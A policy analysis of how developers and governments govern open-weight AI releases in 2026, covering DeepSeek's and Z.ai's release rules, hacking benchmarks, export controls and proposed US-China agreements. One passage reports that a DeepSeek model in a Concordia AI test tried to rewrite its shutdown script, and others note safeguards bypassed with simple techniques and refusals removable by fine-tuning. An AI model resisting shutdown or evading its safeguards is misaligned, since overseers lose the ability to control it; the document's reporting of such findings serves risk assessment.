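The United States and China could first agree on rules for publication. Each would promise that laboratories on its territory would not publish weights above an agreed level of ability until testers from both countries had examined them. A breach would be unusually easy to detect because the other government could see the published model. Inspectors would not have to search for secret data centres or track private copies. Leaks and anonymous releases would be harder to attribute, and the promise would not cover models that laboratories kept to themselves.

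The US and China have some common ground for such an agreement. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, argue that verification could allow more cooperation on risks that cross borders. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that both governments have signed a statement backing open-source models with "strong security assurance". Their experts would have to turn that phrase into tests that a model could pass or fail.

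The next ten leading open-weight releases would be enough to test this agreement fairly, and at the recent pace they would all be out in less than a year. The trial would mainly measure how often both institutes finished before publication, how often they agreed on the result, and whether a developer held back a model that failed. The two governments would also need to record whether a developer in a third country published an equally capable model in the meantime.

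## What open-weight developers now require before release

An agreement to test models before publication can work only if developers are willing to withhold weights. In 2026 several Chinese laboratories began to do so, usually for about two weeks, and in December DeepSeek set out conditions under which it would not publish a model's weights at all. These rules make testing before release more likely. They will probably stop few releases, because they depend largely on how a model compares with its rivals, and one developer with looser standards can make it easier for all the others to release.

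### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as an online service on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to harden the model first. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, report that security partners vetted by the company tested the model in controlled settings before other customers got the service, and that the weights came last. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, later than it had announced.

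Z.ai's own test results show why it hesitated:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, with a two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 |

GLM-5.3 improved modestly at finding flaws but more than doubled its scores at exploiting them. On CyberGym, it scored slightly higher than two closed models, Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6), though it trailed both at exploitation.

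The delay gave the security partners time with the model before attackers could run it privately, but it did not produce strong safeguards. After the release, Anthropic's researchers bypassed them in most attempts using simple techniques, and Epoch AI built its Firefox attacks without triggering any safeguards. Neither result shows how the model would have behaved without the extra two weeks of work, so the review may have helped in ways these tests missed.

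### Conditions in the licence

Z.ai's model card lists a custom licence for GLM-5.3 that lets people run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it and use it commercially. According to IT之家, organisations must undergo a security review only if they have annual turnover above $10 billion and want to offer GLM-5.3 to outside customers as a model service.

This condition covers the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, through which many businesses would use the model. It does not cover a hosting provider with a turnover of $1 billion, or anyone who runs the model privately. KIberblick puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, which three 80-gigabyte chips would supply. A small company could therefore easily host the model, and an attacker could use that company's service instead. The review could still make the largest services safer for ordinary customers.

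Other developers' licences require less. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with them. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 also had an extra condition for large companies, but it only required them to display the model's name on products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

### Other models that went online before their weights

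By early December 2026, Z.ai and MiniMax each had a model online but had not yet published its weights. The table compares these with three earlier cases.

| Model | Service opened | Weights published | Developer's explanation or precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July, after 11 days | Promised the weights by that date |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August, after 14 days | Further safety evaluation |
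| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | By 5 November, after 13 days at most | Reduced the model's hacking skills |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Pending | "Safety hardening" |
| MiniMax M4 | 3 December | Pending | Safety evaluations |

MiniMax withheld only M4's weights, and customers could use the model from launch day. M4 is therefore a delayed release, at least for now.

A delay between offering a model as a service and releasing its weights is weak evidence of caution, because it also makes the company the only seller of its new model for a time. Kimi K3's delay was almost as long as GLM-5.3's, but British and American testers found that K3 attempted every hacking task they gave it.

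Moonshot instead made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. Alibaba and Tencent say they will also reduce their advanced models' hacking abilities because of the risks of open release, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). Unlike a delay, reducing these abilities could protect people for as long as the weights circulate. But the protection would not last long if the developer had only suppressed the skills after training, because fine-tuning could restore them.

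### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Three months after GLM-5.3 came out, Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework for deciding when to release weights. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that someone has deliberately made harmful. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and follow reports of how people use them.
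- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further precautions. The developer can open access in stages, limit the weights to approved users, or offer the model through an API while it decides.
- **Red:** The model crosses a red line, an outcome that the framework treats as unacceptable, such as serious help with a biological attack. The developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

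If a model enters the red zone only after its weights are public, the framework has to rely on defences controlled by others, such as hosting providers and download sites, rather than by the developer.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, for three reasons. People can run downloaded weights without supervision. Publication gives the model to every kind of user at once, from beginners to well-funded teams. A skilled team may also be able to make the model more capable by fine-tuning it, so evaluators have to estimate the most it could do.

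Suppose a society can cope with attackers whose AI tools score up to 60 on a hypothetical scale of danger. A closed model scores 75, but its provider's filters hold attackers to the equivalent of 55, which is within the limit. An open model scores 58 at release, well below the closed model, but fine-tuning raises it to 65, which is over the limit.

As in the Centre for Future Generations' proposal, the limit rises as society's defences improve, so the same society might later cope with a score of 70. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to weigh a model's danger against how well society can absorb the harm, and do not propose a fixed score. This is sensible in principle, but a developer eager to publish could easily underestimate the danger or overestimate society's defences.

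The framework's example of staged release is GLM-5.3, a model made by one of the two organisations behind the framework. Its weights still became available to everyone. Staged release gives defenders time, but only the yellow zone's stricter options, such as limiting access to approved researchers, would keep the weights from attackers.

The framework leaves out loss of control, the risk that an AI system might escape its operators' direction. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. In Concordia AI's own recent test, however, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script much more often without provider filters than with them. This was only one test of one model, but it is a reason to include the risk.

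### DeepSeek's policy step by step

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules for managing serious risks, which 程 (2026) describes in detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek restates its commitment to open weights and describes a process that starts by separating the decision to offer a model online from the decision to publish its weights. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), approval for online use does not count as approval to publish the weights.

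DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological risks;
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large numbers of people;
- loss of control.

In each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains the second question with the difference between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to. A harmless inclination offers little reassurance when weights are downloadable, because fine-tuning can change it. DeepSeek partly allows for this by turning off its server-side filters when testing every model it may publish.

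DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading models available only through a controlled service. It uses the result to place the model in one of three tiers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek does this separately for each area, so a model with an average overall score can still face the strictest rules for hacking.

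| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, completed tests without server filters, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Committee approval and a red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin |

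For its red-line analysis, DeepSeek uses limits from a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Evaluators consider where people would use the model, who might misuse it and which of its abilities would make harm possible. They also record how severe and likely the harm is, how uncertain they are, and how much risk the release adds, both by itself and on top of earlier releases. The safety margin is the gap between the red line and the risk that remains after all precautions.

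DeepSeek's ethics committee decides on L2 and L3 models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. If the committee finds the risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can suspend the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

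DeepSeek promises to state in the model card, once a release is approved, which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish. It has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, and it relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. Outsiders would therefore know that DeepSeek found a margin but might not know how wide it was.

The policy's status is uncertain. On 4 December, a day after publication, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) found that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek may have been correcting the policy or reconsidering it.

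### How rivals' releases move the tiers

DeepSeek assigns a model to a tier by comparing it with other models, so a model can move to a less strict tier without becoming safer. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 100 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 130, and the red line is 120. Laboratories A and B follow DeepSeek's rules, and laboratory C has none.

| Event | Best open model beforehand | Tier | Red-line analysis required? |
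|---|---|---|---|
| A proposes a model scoring 105 | 100 | L2 | Yes; A approves and publishes it |
| B proposes a model scoring 104 | 105 | L1 | No |
| C publishes a model scoring 122 | 105 | None | No |
| B proposes a model scoring 121 | 122 | L1 | No |

B's first model would have been L2 if B had finished it before A published. It is now L1 and needs only an ordinary evaluation. But A's analysis does not show that B's model is safe, because the two models may have different weaknesses and B may have filtered its training data less carefully.

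B's second model is a bigger problem because it scores above the red line but counts as L1, since C has already published something stronger. The red line is fixed, but DeepSeek's tiers require B to check it only for models at L2 or above, so B does not have to check it for this one. The policy's general ban on releases with unacceptable risk could still stop the model if the ordinary evaluation revealed the danger.

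Fixed red lines therefore only partly solve the problem. If every leading developer followed DeepSeek's rules, each model that set a new open-weight record would get a red-line analysis, and the first to cross the line should fail it. A single developer without rules is enough to defeat this protection. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring a red-line analysis of any model above a fixed level of ability, whatever its rivals had published. Even then, protection would depend on how consistently its experts judged where the line was.

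Supporters of the marginal-risk argument would defend B's decision because attackers who want a model that scores 121 can already use C's, which scores 122. This is reasonable when the models are near-copies. But B's model might run on cheaper hardware or be better at one stage of an attack, and a second source makes it harder for download sites to remove the danger. DeepSeek's evaluators are supposed to record the cumulative effect of releases. The policy would be stronger if a large enough cumulative risk could move a model out of L1.

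Progress at closed laboratories can also loosen the requirements for a given model. A model scoring 132 would be L3 if the frontier is at 130. If a closed company then released a model scoring 145, the first model would become L2, and DeepSeek would no longer need to document a safety margin for it. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by several months, so few of DeepSeek's models are likely to be L3 in any area.

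The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai has a similar weakness. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the closed frontier and lighter checks for those well below it, but a model well below the frontier in 2027 could be more dangerous than anything available in 2025. Tse and colleagues do ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated risk calls for a different threshold, which would help if developers did it.

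The tier also depends on which test the developer uses. GLM-5.3 would have been L3 for hacking before its release based on Z.ai's CyberGym figures, because it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws. It would probably have been L2 based on exploitation, where it trailed those models but more than doubled GLM-5.2's score. A developer could therefore choose its tier by picking tests after seeing the results. DeepSeek could prevent this by naming the tests in advance and using the highest tier that any of them produced.

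### What a two-week delay achieves

Z.ai's delay lasted 14 days. AI Security Institute testers estimated that leading open models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so a delay of two weeks lengthens a lag of that size by about 7% to 12%. Two weeks is enough time for a browser maker to ship two rounds of weekly fixes, but it makes almost no difference to a hospital that updates slowly.

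The delay is more useful to testers. A second week might have let the British and American institutes run more of their tests on Kimi K3, but they would still have needed the weights to find out what fine-tuning could add. If Z.ai gives outside testers only its filtered service, even a long delay won't let them answer that question, which is the most important one.

A standard delay would not slow the overall pace of releases either. If every laboratory waited two weeks, each model would arrive two weeks later, but new ones would still appear about once a month. A delay slows the spread of a dangerous ability only if it is longer for more dangerous models.

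In borderline cases, DeepSeek's L3 rule could delay a release by several months rather than prevent it. If a model reached the frontier and the red-line analysis found no safety margin, DeepSeek would have to withhold the weights. If it proposed the same model again four months later, after closed companies had moved ahead, the model might then be L2, and DeepSeek could publish it with committee approval and strict safeguards. The red-line analysis should still stop a model that was clearly too dangerous.

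### Refusals, checks and rivals

It is not yet known whether any developer has refused to release a model under rules like these. Alibaba has kept some of its best Qwen models closed, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding weights for safety or to sell more API access. Developers could show the difference by publishing how many models they assessed, which tier each fell into, and how many they held back or changed.

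Developers mostly check their own compliance. DeepSeek requires its evaluation teams to be independent of its release teams, but its committee includes members of the model and product teams, who may want new models released on time. Liu (刘) doubts that companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. An outside member with the power to block a release would be a stronger safeguard than an expert who attends by invitation.

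程 reports that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 independently, and that Concordia published the results on 25 November. If 0813 refers to 13 August, as DeepSeek's naming suggests, the assessment appeared more than three months after the model was ready. Concordia also helped write the red lines DeepSeek uses and the framework it developed with Z.ai. Its expertise is valuable, but a second evaluator that had not helped write the rules would make the results more convincing.

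Competitors' behaviour matters most, because a laboratory without rules can publish a dangerous model and lower the tier assigned to every similar model that follows. A careful developer would then lose users by delaying its own model, and the delay would do little to keep the capability from attackers. Shared red lines would reduce the pressure to release if all leading laboratories applied them. So far, developers have different licences, delays and tests.

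Z.ai's GLM-5.4 and MiniMax's M4 are the next cases to watch. If the companies publish their evaluation results with the weights, outsiders can repeat the tests and see whether the hardening lasts. Outsiders could also compare each downloaded model with the version that was online at launch to find out whether the companies changed the weights during the delay.

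## What governments require of open-weight releases

As of early December 2026, no major government requires open-weight developers to get safety approval before publishing a model. China comes closest. Its companies must register before they export certain AI technology, although the government promises almost automatic permission for open releases. The European Union can order a dangerous model off its market, but developers do not need its permission to publish. The American safety review does not cover open-weight models. Most releases therefore still depend on companies' own rules, such as DeepSeek's.

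| Jurisdiction | Main rules in early December 2026 | Could they delay or stop an open release? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary testing of some closed models; voluntary accord with six companies; export orders to individual companies | Only an export order might, and nobody has tried one on open weights |
| European Union | AI Act, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | Yes, through an order to restrict or withdraw a model |
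| China | Compulsory registration before exporting listed AI technology; stricter controls in draft | Yes, though the draft offers open releases automatic licences |
| United Kingdom | No law specifically on releasing AI models | No |

### The United States

The strongest American action so far concerned closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence for its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered transfers to any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown calls this step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the controls within about four weeks, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

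An order like this works quickly when one company controls all access to a model, but it would be much less useful against open weights. American export rules generally exclude software that is already public, so the department would have to act before publication, and whether it could forbid an American company to publish is unsettled. It would have even less power over Z.ai or Moonshot, because their weights start out in China.

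The US government's regular safety review is voluntary and exempts open-weight models. In June President Trump signed an order that lets officials examine certain models during the 30 days before release, and on 4 August the administration told companies which models qualify. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a report for The Wall Street Journal, describes these as closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The review will probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX, and companies may disagree with officials about what counts as state of the art.

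The exemption may not be permanent. People familiar with the framework said open-weight models could face review later if their abilities jumped, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). But if officials notice the jump only after a developer has published the weights, a review can warn defenders but not prevent the release. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The administration briefed companies on the framework eleven days after Nvidia published its open letter.

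A voluntary review can still change what companies do. MacCarthy considers the current review voluntary in name only, because the government could threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework. If the administration extended the review to American open-weight models, most developers would probably cooperate. A 30-day review would last more than twice as long as Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, and testers would need the weights themselves during that time.

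On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a separate accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight.

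All the signatories except Anthropic have published open weights, so the accord could improve the checks on some American releases. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to a December 2026 Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But none of the leading Chinese developers signed, and the reported terms would not stop a signatory from publishing a model its own board had approved. Open Magazine reports that Washington is considering giving the accord legal force.

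Congress has not settled the matter either. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. The draft would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's October 2026 report *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The court test would be especially hard to meet for open weights, because the government would have to prove imminent danger before anyone had misused the model, and recent developers have published the weights only about two weeks after opening a service.

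Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a strong AI law more likely, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Hedlin would rather pay American developers to make safer open models than ban open weights. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose models met set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. This would give American companies a reason to accept testing before release, but it would not constrain a Chinese developer that never applied for the money.

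### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, including those based elsewhere. A developer must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to businesses that build on its model. The Act waives these two duties if the developer publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, together with information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

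This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act defines by their high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The last two duties are hard to meet with open weights, because a developer cannot protect a file from theft after publishing it and may never hear about an incident on somebody else's computer.

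Some important open models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, fall below the threshold, but newer ones could easily exceed it. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use, and many large models use only some of their weights at a time. A model that uses 50 billion weights per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would therefore need

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

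A developer can also lose the exemption through its choice of licence. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require separate commercial licences for some uses. GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review from very large companies that want to sell access to the model. This condition is for safety, but it might still disqualify GLM-5.3 from the exemption. Developers that want to keep the exemption have a reason to drop such conditions.

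The developers' duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could start enforcing them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

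The Commission could use these powers to stop a release if it acted in the short gap between the model's launch as a service and the publication of its weights, which would leave little time for tests. After publication, a withdrawal order could remove the model from download sites and commercial hosts in Europe, but private copies would remain. A fine would also deter Google much more than a Chinese start-up with no European business.

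The Act does not cover most people who modify models. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third as much computation as the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that much computation.

### China

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source and openness", and also called for security, controllability and better protection against loss of control. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues that the speech did not endorse open weights unconditionally. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the phrase about openness to a government plan from 2017, before modern language models existed.

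Webster thinks that Beijing could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means. If so, officials must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Officials also had reasons to welcome the releases. Open models spread Chinese technology abroad, attract investors and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also let others supply the chips needed to run them, which are scarce in China because of American export controls.

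Officials have not said what would change their minds. Webster doubts that they fear dissidents using open models to organise a revolt, because China already checks identities and monitors communications online, and the strongest models need expensive hardware. Attacks on Chinese computer systems seem a more likely trigger. Eleven days after Webster published this analysis on 17 August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which was more than twice as good as its predecessor at exploiting flaws, so even that improvement apparently did not change officials' minds.

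China's existing AI rules deal mainly with political content and social stability, according to Webster in The Next Web. The legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 include a comprehensive AI law, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that officials have published no draft.

#### The October export controls

In July, Chinese officials talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about tougher measures that would limit foreign access to China's best models. *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the risk-intelligence company RANE, reports that these might have included licensing for open-weight as well as closed models.

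The proposal that followed on 16 October is milder. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry wants to add 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. A state-affiliated explainer, republished in 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), mentions thresholds of 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion weights and a place among the ten most capable models in the world. The training threshold is ten times the EU's. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, exceeds the size threshold.

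The draft treats a restricted model differently depending on how it reaches foreign users. The table follows the ministry's explanation in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

| How a restricted model goes abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes it as open source | Covered, with automatic licensing |
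| The company runs it in its own cloud abroad | Covered; automatic licensing can apply |
| The company installs it on other servers abroad | Covered; may need an ordinary licence |
| The technology is already public | Outside the controls |

The last exemption reflects the fact that a government cannot usefully license something anyone can download. It also means that if a company publishes a model before officials object, later exports of that model fall outside the controls. Officials can still examine the company's next model, because it is not yet published.

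The draft could still block an open release if officials classified the model as a prohibited technology. Among other things, it would ban technology that uses AI to create and mutate malicious code, but it would only restrict technology that uses AI to help find security flaws. A general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3 can help with both tasks. The ministry promises automatic licensing for open-source AI but has not explained how it would treat such a model. The draft would also ban models trained on what China calls "core data", whatever their size.

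China already requires exporters of the listed technologies to register. The requirement runs from 16 October until the final rules take effect, according to a Ministry of Commerce statement reproduced in both 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) and ChinaTalk's October 2026 analysis *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The public consultation closed on 15 November.

Yuyuan Tantian, the account behind the explainer, is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. It said that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the steps for open release and licensing abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) notes that neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions. DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash-1017 the day after registration began. The account did not name the models involved, but if this was one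 of them, registration delayed it by a day at most.

China's licensing procedure is not yet a real barrier to open-weight releases, but it could become one. Officials learn which models companies plan to release, and they could replace automatic licensing with a safety review if they became more worried about cyberattacks.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, around Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents that affect national security. The governments then set up a dialogue and an incident channel. On the day of the summit, however, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is".

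The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that the countries needed some joint guardrails, but did not specify any. Bessent said the two countries had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's November 2026 report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

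None of these reported outcomes limits the publication of weights. As the September summit began, Hedlin wrote that the question had received surprisingly little attention. The statement on open-source AI that both countries signed at APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, comes closest to a limit, but it sets no test that a model could fail.

The incident channel might still help. If American investigators traced a series of attacks to an altered Chinese model, they could quickly tell officials in Beijing, who could press the developer to strengthen the safeguards in its next release.

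Hedlin thinks an agreement on open weights would be easier if the United States had frontier open models of its own. At present, China would have to promise much more than the United States, because most of the affected companies are Chinese, and Beijing could see American safety proposals as an attempt to hold back its industry. More hopefully, the Chinese explainer on export controls argues that many institutions and governments can do their own risk assessments, because testing an open model costs far less than training one. That fits Loke and Casper's proposal for joint testing, but neither government has promised to act on the results.

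### Capability limits and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a shared ceiling on how far AI may surpass human ability. Developers could raise the ceiling in steps after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's November 2026 report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Such a pact would not bind developers that did not join, and OpenAI has no power over DeepSeek or Moonshot.

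The ceiling could help open-weight developers catch up. If closed companies reached it in January and stopped there, a developer six months behind could reach the same level in July. Because open models would lack a provider's safeguards, an agreement that included open-weight developers would need either a lower ceiling for them or a rule against publishing models close to the original ceiling.

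OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the actual tokens in a passage the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gave every correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. Anyone with the weights can calculate perplexity on private text that the developer has never seen, so open models would be unusually easy to check. But perplexity can miss what matters for safety, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at long hacking tasks without making it better at predicting text. In the December 2026 post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objects that the measure is easy to game and would push companies towards that kind of training.

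Britain plans to seek a Manchester Compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. The Prime Minister's Office says in its November 2026 announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The home governments of all the leading open-weight developers would take part in the negotiations, which OpenAI's proposal cannot guarantee.

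G20 declarations do not bind companies, so the compact would affect DeepSeek only if China put it into a law, a licensing rule or an instruction to developers. Britain itself may wait to legislate, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The independent checks would be the most useful part of the compact for open weights, if governments agreed to require them before publication.

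### Whether a ban would work

A compulsory test has little effect if developers can still publish models that fail it. MacCarthy would enforce a ban on those models through download sites and cloud companies, but Peng expects such a ban to burden only law-abiding Americans.

They are partly talking about different people. Imagine that 10,000 businesses and 100 criminal groups use an open model when the United States bans it. Most businesses would obey under either theory:

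| Users after the ban | If MacCarthy is right | If Peng is right |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses (10,000 before) | 500 | 500 |
| Criminal groups (100 before) | 40 | 95 |

The number of criminals who stopped using the model would settle the dispute, but total downloads would not, because they would fall by about 95% in both cases. The last column describes what could happen if other countries did not join the ban.

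A ban would probably achieve more against a large model than a small one, at least until somebody produced a smaller model with the same abilities. Kimi K3 needs about twenty data-centre chips, so many attackers would depend on a cloud company or hosting provider that a ban could reach. GLM-5.3 can run on three, which a small group could buy or rent abroad.

Researchers could learn a good deal about the effects of removing models without waiting for a national ban, because download sites sometimes remove models that break their rules, including versions with their safeguards stripped out. A research team could follow the next 50 removals for three months, alongside 50 similar models that stay online. It would record how soon copies appeared elsewhere, which hosting providers offered them, and what criminals paid for access on underground markets. Security companies could report how often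 they saw each model used in attacks.

MacCarthy's case would be much stronger if copies took weeks to reappear, prices rose and attackers moved to weaker models. But if the same attackers were using the same models again within days, Peng would be right about the people who matter most for safety. Removal by one website is a weaker measure than a legal ban on every American host, so evidence that it worked would strengthen MacCarthy's case more than evidence that it failed would weaken it.

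Peng's claim about the burden on American companies needs separate evidence. If a model were banned, economists could compare American businesses that had relied on it with similar businesses in countries that still allowed it. They could measure how many switched to another model, what the switch cost, and whether developers moved their releases abroad. The cost might be small if an approved model of similar quality were available, but a ban on every strong open model could be expensive for American companies while attackers elsewhere kept using those models.
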